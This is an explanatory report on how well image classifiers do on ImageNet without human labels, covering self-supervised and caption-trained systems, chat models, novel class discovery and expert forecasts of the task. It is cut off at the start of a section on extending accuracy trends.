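The best evidence on what the labels add comes from giving the system fewer of them. Grill and colleagues fine-tuned BYOL on 1% and 10% of ImageNet's labels:

| Share of labels | Supervised ResNet-50 | BYOL, ResNet-50 | BYOL, ResNet-200, 2× wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.4% | 53.2% | 71.2% |
| 10% | 56.4% | 68.8% | 77.7% |
| 100% | 76.5% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

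The bottom-right figure comes from a linear probe and the other BYOL figures from fine-tuning, so the last gain in that column is probably slightly understated. Even so, the large BYOL network reached most of its final accuracy with 13 labelled photographs per class, and the other 99% of the labels added only about eight points. The supervised network gained 51 points from the same labels. Making the network bigger also helped far more when labels were scarce, adding 18 points with 1% of the labels but only about five when both sizes had a linear probe trained on all of them.

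With those 13 photographs per class, the same number Karpathy could look at, the large BYOL network had a top-5 error of 10.5%. Karpathy's error was 5.1% and the second annotator's was 12.0%. With 10% of the labels, the network's error was 6.3%. These networks are from 2020, and newer backbones would very likely need fewer labels to do as well.

BYOL's 71.2% is also close to the 70.4% that Baydar and Akbas reached in 2025 by clustering without any labels. Reaching similar accuracy without BYOL's 12,800 labels took about five more years and a much better backbone.

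Training on the full set of labels also lets the probe learn patterns in how ImageNet was labelled, including its mistakes. DINOv3 scores 88.4%, above the 87.9% ceiling for a perfect observer, so some of its "correct" answers must repeat mistakes in the labels. It could only have learned to repeat them from the probe's training labels. This is one reason to prefer the ReaL score when comparing DINOv3 with people.

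Labels also guided the design of the backbones, even though the backbones were trained without them. Oquab and colleagues developed DINOv2's recipe from iBOT through a series of changes, such as more prototypes and larger batches, while tracking ImageNet accuracy. They aimed mainly to improve the nearest-neighbour score, which rose from 74.5% to 82.0%, while the linear probe rose only from 83.2% to 84.5%. This tuning doesn't seem to have produced a recipe that works well only on ImageNet's validation photographs, because DINOv2's lead over iBOT was larger on the newer ImageNet-V2 photographs (six points) than on the validation set (4.2). Siméoni and colleagues also chose their probe's settings on the validation photographs, so their 88.4% for DINOv3 may be slightly high. On ImageNet-V2, DINOv3 scored 81.4%, about the same as the best networks trained on captions.

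### How much the choice of images contributes

A program selected DINOv2's training images for their similarity to pictures in ImageNet and other curated collections. It used no labels or text, only features from an earlier self-supervised network that had been trained on the larger ImageNet collection. The selection therefore relied on people's earlier work in gathering and checking pictures, both for the example pictures and for the network used to measure similarity.

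DINOv3 uses ImageNet more directly. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion Instagram images and used DINOv2's features to sort them into a hierarchy of clusters, from 200 million small ones to 25,000 large ones. They then drew a balanced sample of 1.7 billion images. To this they added ImageNet's training photographs, without labels, and images similar to those in chosen datasets. The ImageNet photographs are less than 0.1% of the collection but fill 10% of the training batches. Over a million steps with 4,096 images each, that comes to about 320 passes through ImageNet.

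One experiment suggests that training on ImageNet's pictures isn't the main reason these networks do well on the benchmark. Oquab and colleagues trained a network on the larger ImageNet collection after removing all 1,000 of the benchmark's classes, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.3%. A network can evidently learn features that separate whippets from Italian greyhounds without training on the benchmark's pictures of either, although the collection still contained many related categories.

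Networks trained on uncurated images have also improved a great deal:

- SEER reached 77.5% in 2021. Its successor, with ten billion parameters and two billion Instagram images, reached 79.8% in 2022, still slightly below a DINO network less than a hundredth of its size that had trained on ImageNet alone.
- Without curation, DINOv2's method still beat every result from before 2023, with 83.3%, and DINOv3's reached 84.8% even in a shortened training run.
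- Web-DINO, a network with seven billion parameters that Siméoni and colleagues describe as scaled up without data curation, reached 85.9% in their tests. DINOv2 scored 87.3% in the same tests with about a sixth of the parameters.

Curation therefore adds much less to ImageNet accuracy than the labels do, but it matters more for finer distinctions. On a test of plant and animal species, the DINOv3 method scored 70.1% after training on raw images and 87.0% after training on the final mixture.

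The linear probe also understates how much curating the training images improves ImageNet accuracy. In Siméoni and colleagues' comparison, replacing the curated mixture with raw images lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with a linear probe but by 4.5 points with nearest neighbours, because a probe can use its million labels to compensate for less organised features. Clustering systems have no labels and depend on finding the right neighbours, so they would probably lose at least as much accuracy as the nearest-neighbour test did if their backbones were trained on uncurated images.

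## Systems that learn from captions instead of labels

A model trained only on images can't name what they show until someone gives it labels. Captions can supply the names instead, because photographs on the web often come with a few words about what they show. Systems trained on these pairs can classify ImageNet's photographs given only the class names, and the best match its labels about 85% to 88% of the time. Researchers disagree about whether training on captions counts as learning without labels.

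### How CLIP works

The best-known system of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it like this:

1. Collect 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanies it.
2. Take a batch of 32,768 pairs. An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns each caption into a list of the same length.
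3. Compute the cosine similarity between every image and every caption in the batch, about a billion combinations.
4. Adjust both encoders so that true pairs become more similar and all other combinations less similar.

The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, with captions in place of second crops, so the model has to match each image to its own caption among all those in the batch. The temperature starts at 0.07 and changes during training. Swapping images and captions gives a second loss, and training minimises the average of the two.

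Suppose a batch has only two captioned photographs, one of a whippet and one of a teapot. The whippet photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the teapot's. At the starting temperature, the whippet photograph's loss is 0.06, compared with 0.69 if the two similarities were equal.

Radford and colleagues first trained the network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler version that ignored word order. Switching from predicting words to matching captions with images made training another four times more efficient.

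In zero-shot classification, a program writes each of the 1,000 class names into a sentence such as "A photo of a whippet". The text encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the program picks the sentence most similar to the photograph. These lists serve the same function as the weights of a linear probe, but they come from the class names instead of 1.28 million labels.

CLIP's top-1 accuracy was 76.2%, about the same as a supervised ResNet-50. An earlier attempt at the same task, in 2017, had reached 11.5%. CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 95%, which is an error of about 5% and so roughly level with Karpathy's 5.1%. It got there in the same year as self-supervised features with a labelled probe, and without training on any of ImageNet's labels. (Radford and colleagues do say that they repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets while developing it.)

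### Zero-shot accuracy since 2021

Most of the improvement since CLIP came within a year. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced BASIC, which used a larger network, larger batches and 16 times as many pairs as CLIP. *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model that also learns to write captions. The two highest results come from *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), which introduced a training algorithm named Lion, and *M2-Encoder* (2024), which introduced a model trained in Chinese and English. More recent systems include Google DeepMind's *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) and Meta's *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

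| Date | System | Training pairs | Zero-shot top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | CLIP | 400 million | 76.2% |
| November 2021 | BASIC | 6.6 billion | 85.7% |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 4.8 billion | 86.3% |
| February 2023 | Model trained with Lion | – | 88.3% |
| January 2024 | M2-Encoder | – | 88.5% |
| February 2025 | SigLIP 2 | 10 billion | 85.0% |
| April 2025 | Perception Encoder | 5.4 billion | 85.4% |

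BASIC and CoCa learned from JFT, Google's internal collection of labelled images, as well as from captions. CoCa treats the labels as text, so a picture of a cat might have the caption "a photo of the cat, animal". BASIC's image encoder first trained on labels in the ordinary supervised way, according to Yu and colleagues. Bolya and colleagues think JFT is "likely tuned for ImageNet". Their own 85.4% is therefore a better guide to what captions can do without a labelled collection. People did correct the captions of 265,000 videos to improve the program that captioned some of the training data, but the network already scored 85.2% before the video training.

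The two highest scores are also suspicious because they exceed the 87.9% ceiling for a perfect observer, and a system that never trained on ImageNet's labels shouldn't be able to repeat their mistakes. A system trained on text found around pictures could still learn some of the same mistakes, because ImageNet's photographs came from image searches, which rely partly on such text. It could also have trained on the test photographs themselves.

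### Test images in the training data

A collection of billions of web images may well include some of ImageNet's validation photographs. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-copies of images from 35 test sets and found them for 2.2% of the images in the median set. The copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and the largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird species. Their detector may have missed some copies, and they couldn't check for this across 400 million images. Yu and colleagues were more cautious. Before training CoCa, they removed 3.6 million images that were too close to their test sets.

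Training images that merely resemble the test images seem to matter more. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) removed the 50 million images most similar to their test sets from a collection of 200 million captioned images, and accuracy changed drastically. This means that "zero-shot" scores depend heavily on what was in the training data. It isn't evidence of cheating, because any system does better on the kinds of picture it was trained on.

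### Chat models on ImageNet

Multimodal chat models are given a picture and a question, and they answer in words. The most recent careful test on ImageNet appears to be by Kisel and colleagues, from March 2026. They used the 31,250 validation photographs from 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals because the labels for those are unreliable. They scored every system against both the original labels and their own corrected ones. The table gives each chat model's result in the question format where it scored higher.

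| System | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat model | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | Chat model | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | Chat model | 64.3% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Chat model | 62.0% | 70.6% |
| PaliGemma 2 | Chat model | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions, zero-shot | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| DINOv3 | Images only, labelled nearest neighbours | 84.2% | 85.6% |
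| EVA-02 | Supervised | 90.1% | 90.0% |

The corrected scores are slightly high because any answer counts as right for the 4.3% of photographs that show nothing from an ImageNet class. Without those photographs, GPT-4o would score 81.6%.

Correcting the labels helped the chat models most and EVA-02 not at all, because it had learned ImageNet's mistakes from its training labels. The effect was even larger on 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. GPT-4o rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and overtook EVA-02, which rose from 73.6% to 80.5%.

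OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data, so outsiders can't check for contamination by searching it for test images. But if GPT-4o had memorised ImageNet's labels, it would do badly where those labels are wrong. On photographs with one correct class and a wrong original label, GPT-4o gave the correct class 38.3% of the time, compared with 26.8% for EVA-02. Memorised labels therefore probably explain little of GPT-4o's score.

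Poor vision doesn't seem to be the chat models' main problem either. Qwen3-VL takes its image encoder from a version of SigLIP 2 that scores 83.3% by itself on the same photographs, about 15 points more than the full chat model. Much of the loss probably happens between the encoder's features and the written answer, though further training may also have changed the encoder.

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) found the same order a year earlier, with GPT-4o ahead of other chat models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but behind specialised vision systems. Neither test is much of a guide to chat models at the end of 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 because of technical problems with OpenAI's interface.

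### How the wording and the options change the score

The list of options can make a chat model look almost perfect or fairly mediocre. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 625 photographs with different lists:

| Options besides the labelled class | GPT-4o's accuracy, original labels |
|---|---|
| Three random classes | 99.6% |
| Three classes with similar names | 95.9% |
| Three classes that EVA-02 often confuses with it | 90.7% |
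| All 999 other classes | 74.7% |

Only the last row is comparable with an ordinary ImageNet score. Earlier studies mostly avoided the full list, partly because older models couldn't read such a long prompt.

The alternative is to give the model no list, let it answer freely and have a program find the class name closest in meaning. On the 31,250 photographs, GPT-4o did worse this way than with the full list (70.9% against 75.4%), while Qwen3-VL did better (68.7% against 63.9%). Previous work had found free answers worse in general, but it used cruder matching that looked for the class name in the answer. Matching also affects scores when models are given a list, because they sometimes give answers that aren't on it. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 27% of photographs. Its accuracy is 43.4% if all of those answers count as wrong, and 52.7% if they are matched to the nearest listed name.

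Even the order of the pictures can reveal the answer. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten photographs at a time. Its accuracy was higher when all ten came from the same class (86.0%) than when the classes were mixed at random (75.8%), because it tended to give every photograph in a batch the same name.

The accuracy of CLIP-style systems also depends on wording. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for cranes that fly and another for cranes that lift things. For CLIP, adding "A photo of a" before the class name raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 sentences added another 3.5. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP 2 in the same way in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*. It scored 81.1% with ImageNet's original class names, 83.5% with names that people rewrote to fit the pictures better, and 85.0%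 with the rewritten names in several sentences.

Some of those four points come from people adapting the words to the benchmark, which is a mild way of using labels. When Volkov and colleagues used the validation labels to pick the best sentence for each class, accuracy rose to 90.0%. The best sentence for "polecat" was "a origami polecat", which scored 84%, while no other sentence passed 52%. ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats, but only about a third of the photographs in that class show real polecats, so the sentence probably happened to fit the mislabelled ones.

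### Whether a caption is a label

Radford and colleagues list four earlier papers on methods that learn from images and their accompanying text. One paper describes its method as unsupervised, another as self-supervised, a third as weakly supervised and the fourth as supervised. Radford and colleagues call this kind of training "natural language supervision".

The argument for counting these systems as label-free is that nobody annotated the images for the task. The text was already on the web, and its writers weren't trying to train a classifier. People also learn the names of things from what others say, so a machine that never encounters a name has a disadvantage that humans don't have.

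Radford and colleagues tested people under roughly the same conditions as CLIP. Five people looked at each of 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs and chose from 37 breed names, with no example pictures and no web searches. They averaged 53.7%, and CLIP scored 93.5%. One example picture per breed raised the people's average to 75.7%. CLIP had evidently learned far more about breeds than these people had, but it had also been trained on far more captions than they had read. Looking at every image in CLIP's training run for one second each would take 405 years, and children hear very few names by comparison.

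Captions arguably count as labels, because people write them and often include the class name. Pham and colleagues give the example of a dog photograph in a file called "my_golden_retriever.jpg". A system that learns to connect the picture with those words has had a labelled example of a golden retriever. They therefore say that neither CLIP nor their own BASIC is "zero-shot" in the older sense, which requires a system to have had no training data for the class.

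The way Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's data strengthens this objection. They searched for image-text pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. The terms included every entry in WordNet, the database of English words that ImageNet's classes come from. ImageNet's organisers began in much the same way, but they then paid people to check the results.

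Captions are also somewhat like labels in that having more of them helps. Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from standard test sets, including ImageNet's classes, and counted how many training pairs had each concept in both the image and the caption. In collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in that count. If going from 100 pairs to 1,000 adds ten points, the next ten points take 9,000 more pairs. The pattern held after they removed the training images most similar to the tests. It also held when they counted only images or only captions, so the study can't separate the benefit of more captions containing "whippet" from the benefit of more images of whippets.

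Training with and without captions on the same images better separates the effect of the captions from that of the images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) did this with networks of up to seven billion parameters. The image-only networks improved faster with size and data, and they matched CLIP-style ones on standard vision tests and on answering questions about pictures. Captions are therefore not necessary for learning good features. They still influenced the training data, however, because the images came from MetaCLIP, a collection whose makers used captions to select images.

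Captions mainly add the names of the classes. In Kisel and colleagues' tests, the smaller DINOv3 network that they paired with a text encoder reached 81.0% on the original labels without any labelled examples. Captions can replace many labels for this purpose. When Volkov and colleagues classified photographs by comparing SigLIP 2's features with those of labelled examples, they needed between 250 and 500 examples per class to match the results from using class names alone. A trained classifier needs fewer examples, and 16 per class were enough with CLIP's features.

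Training on labels can still raise the ImageNet score, but much of the gain may be specific to ImageNet. A linear probe trained on all the labels raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNet-V2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's method. But it fell by 4.7 points on drawings and other renditions, and by 3.8 points on ObjectNet's difficult pictures of objects.

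The argument against counting captioned images as unlabeled is stronger, so these systems don't learn without labels. But they show that a classifier can reach the 2015 human benchmark without anyone annotating pictures for it. Anyone writing a forecasting question therefore has to specify whether "without labels" rules out captions or only annotations made for the classifier.

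## Expert forecasts for grouping objects of unseen classes

In 2016, researchers asked machine-learning experts when AI would be able to sort photographs of objects it had no labels for. This is the closest thing to a direct expert forecast on classifying images without labels, though the task is easier because the system could learn from labels for other classes. The typical answer was an even chance of success within 4.5 years, and two people who later graded the forecasts judged that AI had succeeded at about that time. Yet experts asked the same question in 2022 thought success was still three years away. Much of this disagreement arises because the question set no standard for accuracy.

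### The question

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the exact wording of 32 tasks, including this one, in which a system has to "correctly group images of previously unseen objects into classes". The system first trains on "a similar labeled dataset containing completely different classes", and the new classes "should be similar to the ImageNet classes". For example, a lab might train a network on labelled photographs of teapots, buses and beagles, then have it sort unlabelled photographs of chairs, canoes and whippets.

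Respondents forecast when the task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to, whether or not any lab would. The forecast date can therefore fall up to a year before anyone publishes a result, or pass without a result if no lab tries.

The wording gives no accuracy threshold. "Correctly" could mean nearly every photograph or just a clear majority, and the two can be years apart.

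The description of the grouping task also makes no comparison with people, although many of the other task descriptions do. The next task on the list is to see one labelled picture of a new object, such as a platypus, and then recognise the object in real scenes "to the extent that a typical human can". Respondents in 2016 expected this to take longer, with a median of eight years for a 50% chance, even though the system gets a labelled example. The comparison with humans probably made the task sound harder.

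The number of classes is also missing, and it greatly affects accuracy. The clustering system ICCE, for example, sorted images from 50 ImageNet classes with 96.7% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 70.4% on all 1,000 classes.

Two other phrases are ambiguous. It isn't clear whether whippets and beagles are "completely different" classes, since both are dogs, and training a network to tell beagles from pugs also helps it with whippets. "Previously unseen" could mean that the system has had no labels for the new objects, or that it has never processed a picture of them. Most of the research described below meets only the first condition, because the systems train on unlabelled photographs of the new classes.

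### Forecasts from 2016 to 2023

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. Each person saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so only 29 people answered this question.

They answered in one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were:

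| Fixed-probabilities framing | | Fixed-years framing | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2 years | Within 10 years | 50% |
| 50% chance | 4.5 years | Within 20 years | 75% |
| 90% chance | 6.5 years | Within 50 years | 99% |

The survey ran in May and June 2016, so the first group gave a 50% chance that the task would be feasible by the end of 2020 and a 90% chance by the end of 2022. The second group's 50% date was mid-2026, three and a half years after the first group's 90% date.

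Respondents were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups' forecasts should have differed only by chance. With about 15 people in each group, chance could explain some of the gap. But AI Impacts found that, for most tasks, people usually give later dates when the question fixes the years. Few respondents can have had a settled view of when machines would match humans at this task.

Grace and colleagues combined the two framings. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, using the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves often used for waiting times. Then they averaged the curves:

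F(t) = [ F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t) ] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that the task is feasible within t years, according to person i's curve, and n is the number of people. The combined forecast is the time at which F(t) reaches 50%.

For example, suppose the median answers in the table came from two people. After 5.3 years, the first person's curve is at about 68% and the second's at about 31%, which average to 50%, so the combined forecast is 5.3 years. This is much closer to the first person's 4.5 years than to the second's ten because the first curve rises so steeply. The 29 actual curves in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* vary more, and their combined forecast was 7.4 years, or late 2023.

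The survey therefore gives three dates for even odds: the end of 2020, late 2023 and mid-2026. Someone could argue that the experts were right, too optimistic or too pessimistic by choosing among them.

The 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), adds almost nothing. Most of its respondents were new, but the researchers also went back to the 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Those 49 people were spread over so many tasks and two framings that each question got very few answers. Apparently only one of them answered this question in the fixed-probabilities framing, and that person gave machines a 50% chance of reaching the milestone within ten years.

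AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost all of the original questions, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The blogger Scott Alexander compared the two surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* and reported a new median date of 2025 for this task. That was four and a half years later than the median date in the original survey, which was run six years earlier.

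The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected responses in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in any of six venues. About 250 of them answered each task question. Forecasts for the 32 tasks repeated from an earlier survey moved one year earlier on average. For this task, the date by which respondents typically gave a 50% chance of success moved by only about a quarter of a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 years later to 2.3 years earlier. That interval is too wide to distinguish no change from a shift of a year or two.

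### How systems discover new classes

Researchers call this task novel class discovery, and the labelled classes show the system what kind of difference to look for.

In *A Unified Objective for Novel Class Discovery*, Fini, Sangineto and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called UNO, which works roughly like this:

1. Train a network on the labelled classes in the ordinary supervised way.
2. Give its classifier extra outputs, one for each new class the system has to find.
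3. For a labelled photograph, use the label as the target. For an unlabelled one, make a pseudo-label by assigning it to one of the new outputs, while spreading the photographs in a batch evenly over those outputs.
4. Train the network to predict the targets for both kinds of photograph at once, using the pseudo-label from one altered copy of a photograph as the target for another copy.

The even spreading in step 3 prevents the system from putting every new photograph in one group, as the balance terms in clustering methods do. The labels help in step 4 because the same features have to separate the labelled classes correctly and the new ones consistently, so the network can't easily sort by background or colour.

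The usual ImageNet test for such methods has 882 labelled classes. The system has to sort photographs from 30 of the other 118, and researchers average the results over three different sets of 30. *Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering* (Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2019) reported 78.3% clustering accuracy, compared with 71.9% for plain k-means on features from a network trained on the labelled classes. UNO reached 90.6% two years later.

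This is an easy version of the task. Thirty classes picked at random from ImageNet include few pairs as similar as a whippet and an Italian greyhound. The system is also told that every unlabelled photograph belongs to a new class, and usually how many new classes there are.

Generalised category discovery removes the first of those advantages by mixing old and new classes in the unlabelled photographs. The system then has to recognise the beagles as beagles and put the whippets in a group of their own. In *Generalized Category Discovery*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) started from a self-supervised DINO backbone and trained it further with contrastive learning, which also pulled together labelled photographs of the same class. They then ran a version of k-means that kept labelled photographs in the group for their class.

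Mixing old and new classes makes a large difference. On 100 ImageNet classes, half of them with labels, the method correctly classified 89.8% of the unlabelled photographs from old classes but only 66.3% of those from new classes. The survey question concerns only accuracy on new classes, which is lower than the overall accuracy of 74.1% that people would usually quote.

*Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery* (Wen, Zhao and Qi, 2023) replaced the k-means step with a trained classifier. The table compares the two methods on new classes only. The datasets include two fine-grained sets, one of 200 bird species and one of 196 car models. Half of the classes in each set had labels.

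| Accuracy on new classes | Vaze and colleagues | Wen, Zhao and Qi |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | 66.3% | 77.9% |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 42.2% | 46.9% |
| Bird species | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Car models | 29.9% | 45.0% |

In 2023, a good method with labels for 500 ImageNet classes still put more than half of the photographs from the other 500 in the wrong groups. Photographs of cars were about as hard to group. A system trained on labels for some car models has learned to sort by model, but it still has to find the small differences that separate the remaining models.

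Better backbones have since raised accuracy a lot, as they have with clustering. Wen, Zhao and Qi's method reached 68.3% accuracy on new bird species and 66.6% on new car models when Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman tested it with a DINOv2 backbone in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023).

By 2025, labels for other classes no longer seemed necessary for the smaller ImageNet tests. ICCE reached 93.7% on a 100-class subset with no labels for any class, well above the 77.9% in the table. A lab allowed to use labels for other classes could therefore sort 100 new ImageNet classes with more than 90% accuracy by ignoring those labels. The result doesn't show that such labels are useless, because the two tests differ in several ways and ICCE had a newer and larger backbone.

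### Who judged the task done

Alexander graded all 32 forecasts from 2016 and gave 2021 as the year when AI first managed this task. That is within months of the first group's median date, the end of 2020, and Alexander judges that the experts got this forecast about right. He names no system, dataset or score to support the year, and says that such dates are "hard and subjective". UNO came out in August 2021 and would fit, but so might other results from that year.

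Patrick Levermore, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded the same forecasts separately. Levermore (2023) asked whether AI had publicly achieved each task by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, and marked this one true. To account for the definition of "feasible", Levermore allowed a lab one of those years to do the work, so the grades test what the experts had said about the first five and a half years. A separate appendix gives the reasons for each grade.

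Levermore and Alexander reached the same verdict, but this is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be, since Levermore thanks Alexander for comments on a draft. They also disagreed about other tasks on the list. For example, Alexander thought AI could write a good high-school history essay by 2023, and Levermore thought it couldn't.

Levermore also scored the forecasts using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Across the 32 tasks, the experts scored 0.21, slightly better than that.

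The experts' score on this task depends on a rounding rule. They gave a 50% chance by 4.5 years and a 90% chance by 6.5 years. Levermore rounded down to 50% for the 5.5-year point, which gives a score of (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Taking the midpoint of the two probabilities instead gives about 70% and a much better score of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If the task was not feasible by then, a 70% forecast would score 0.49.

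So it matters whether the graders were right, which depends on how one fills in the missing details. The table gives three ways to fill them in, each with a 90% threshold.

| Reading of the task | Best evidence | When it became feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 30 new ImageNet classes | UNO, 90.6% in August 2021 | By 2020 or 2021 |
| Sort 100 new ImageNet classes | ICCE, 93.7% in November 2025 | Probably by 2024 |
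| Sort all 1,000 ImageNet classes | ICCE, 70.4% in November 2025 | Not yet shown |

The middle date is a guess based on the definition of "feasible". ICCE's backbone came out in April 2023, and most of its other parts already existed, so a well-funded lab that wanted this result could probably have achieved it within about a year.

The third reading is stricter than the survey's wording, because a system that must sort all 1,000 classes has no other ImageNet classes to learn from. Under the survey's rules, a lab could use labels from another collection, or label 500 of the classes and sort the other 500. Labels for similar classes should help, so 70.4% may well understate what a lab could achieve.

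On the first reading, the graders are right and the experts who answered in the fixed-probabilities framing did very well. On the second, February 2023 was slightly too early to count the task as achieved, and the combined forecast of late 2023 was the best of the three. The second reading seems closer to the question's intended meaning, because thirty classes is a very small sample of ImageNet and k-means could already sort them with about 72% accuracy.

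None of this shows that machines match people at the task, because nobody seems to have measured how well people sort new ImageNet classes after seeing labelled examples of other classes. If the threshold were an untrained person's accuracy, it could be well below 90%, and machines might have passed it before any date in the table.

### Why the 2022 experts put it in the future

If AI could already do this in 2021, the experts who answered "2025" a year later were forecasting something that had already happened. Alexander takes this as a sign that they hadn't kept up with their own field.

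Other tasks support that view. In 2019, a poker program called Pluribus beat top professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, and Alexander's three judges agreed that this completed the survey's poker task. The 2022 respondents gave a median date of 2027 for it. AI Impacts had kept finished tasks on the list so that the surveys would be comparable, and didn't tell respondents which tasks were finished.

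One possible excuse is that respondents assumed a survey about the future would not include a finished task, so they took the question to mean something harder than what they had read about. A few people answered zero years, so the form allowed it, but most would probably hesitate to give that answer.

Alexander tests this excuse with five tasks that AI had not yet done when the survey closed, but that the judges thought ChatGPT could do when it came out three months later. Respondents had no reason to suspect a trick in questions about these tasks, yet their median forecasts ranged from four to ten years. Confusion over being asked about tasks AI had already done therefore can't be the main reason for the late dates.

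Alexander's own explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the current date. They might say "a few years" for a hard task that researchers are making progress on, and say the same six years later. If experts did only this, every forecast date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The dates would have stayed the same if experts had done none of this and learned nothing new. The median task's date moved three years later and this task's date moved 4.5 years later, so this task fits the explanation better than most.

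The 2023 result is also consistent with this. A year after the earlier survey gave a date of 2025, a much larger group of researchers gave nearly the same date, although their dates for most other tasks were earlier than in the previous survey. Either they had seen no relevant progress or they had no strong view about this task to revise. Most researchers at these conferences don't work on category discovery, and its results rarely reach people outside the specialty, as ChatGPT did.

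But a simpler explanation for this task is that many respondents may have thought the existing systems weren't good enough. That explanation doesn't apply to poker, because winning has a clearer meaning than "correctly group". Someone who knew the research well in the summer of 2022 would have seen about 90% accuracy on 30 new classes, but only 66% on new classes in the harder test with 100. They could reasonably have said that AI couldn't yet do this but might in three years. On the second reading in the table, that forecast was about a year too late, which is a good result for a question this vague.

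Some of the 2022 experts probably hadn't heard of the research and others probably required a higher score, but the survey can't distinguish between them because respondents didn't say what accuracy they had in mind. The fixed-years answers from 2016 have the same problem now that their ten years are up. That group gave the task a 50% chance of being feasible by mid-2026. The task was feasible by then if sorting 100 classes with over 90% accuracy is enough, but it may not have been if the system has to do as well on several hundred.

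## Predicting a date from past trends

The surveys asked researchers for their judgement. Forecasters can also use past results to predict a date in three ways: by analogy with supervised systems, by extending the curve of clustering accuracy, or by estimating how much data a system would need. Changing one reasonable assumption can move any of these predictions by years.

### How long supervised systems took

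AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) measured how quickly image classifiers went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. The lower level came from five people (the researchers and some friends) who tried ImageNet using Karpathy's test page. Their top-5 accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. The upper level was Karpathy's top-5 accuracy of 94.9%.

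Machines passed the median in 2012, when the network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error of 15.3%. That figure is for a version trained on extra images, and the usual figure of 16.4% is for the version trained without them. Machines passed Karpathy three years later, in 2015. Reaching the median had taken more than 14 years, counting from LeNet, an early neural network from 1998.

The three-year crossing depends heavily on who took the tests. The best of the five untrained people had an error of 11%, which no contest winner beat until 2014. Starting from that score shortens the crossing to one year. It also shortens to one year if the trained human is the second annotator in Karpathy's study, who had an error of 12.0%, which machines beat in 2013. AI Impacts notes that the five untrained people weren't a random sample and had no time limit, so their scores partly reflect patience.

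Self-supervised features with a classifier trained on labels improved across the same range about as fast. In July 2018, the best linear probe had a top-1 accuracy of 48.7%, which almost certainly means a top-5 accuracy below 81%. By the middle of 2021, such systems had exceeded Karpathy's accuracy. The improvement took three years at most, and the researchers benefited from network designs and hardware that others had developed for supervised learning.

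The precedent is much less useful for clustering, because nobody has measured the range of human scores. An untrained person sorting ImageNet's photographs without the class names would, at a rough guess, score between 63% and 73%. If so, ICCE's 70.4% is already at the untrained level, and adding three years gives late 2028 for the trained level. But it isn't clear what would count as a trained person here, because Karpathy trained by looking at labelled examples, and someone who has done that is no longer sorting without labels.

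Clustering systems may also gain less from better networks than supervised ones did, because they have no labels to show them which differences matter.

### Extending the accuracy curve

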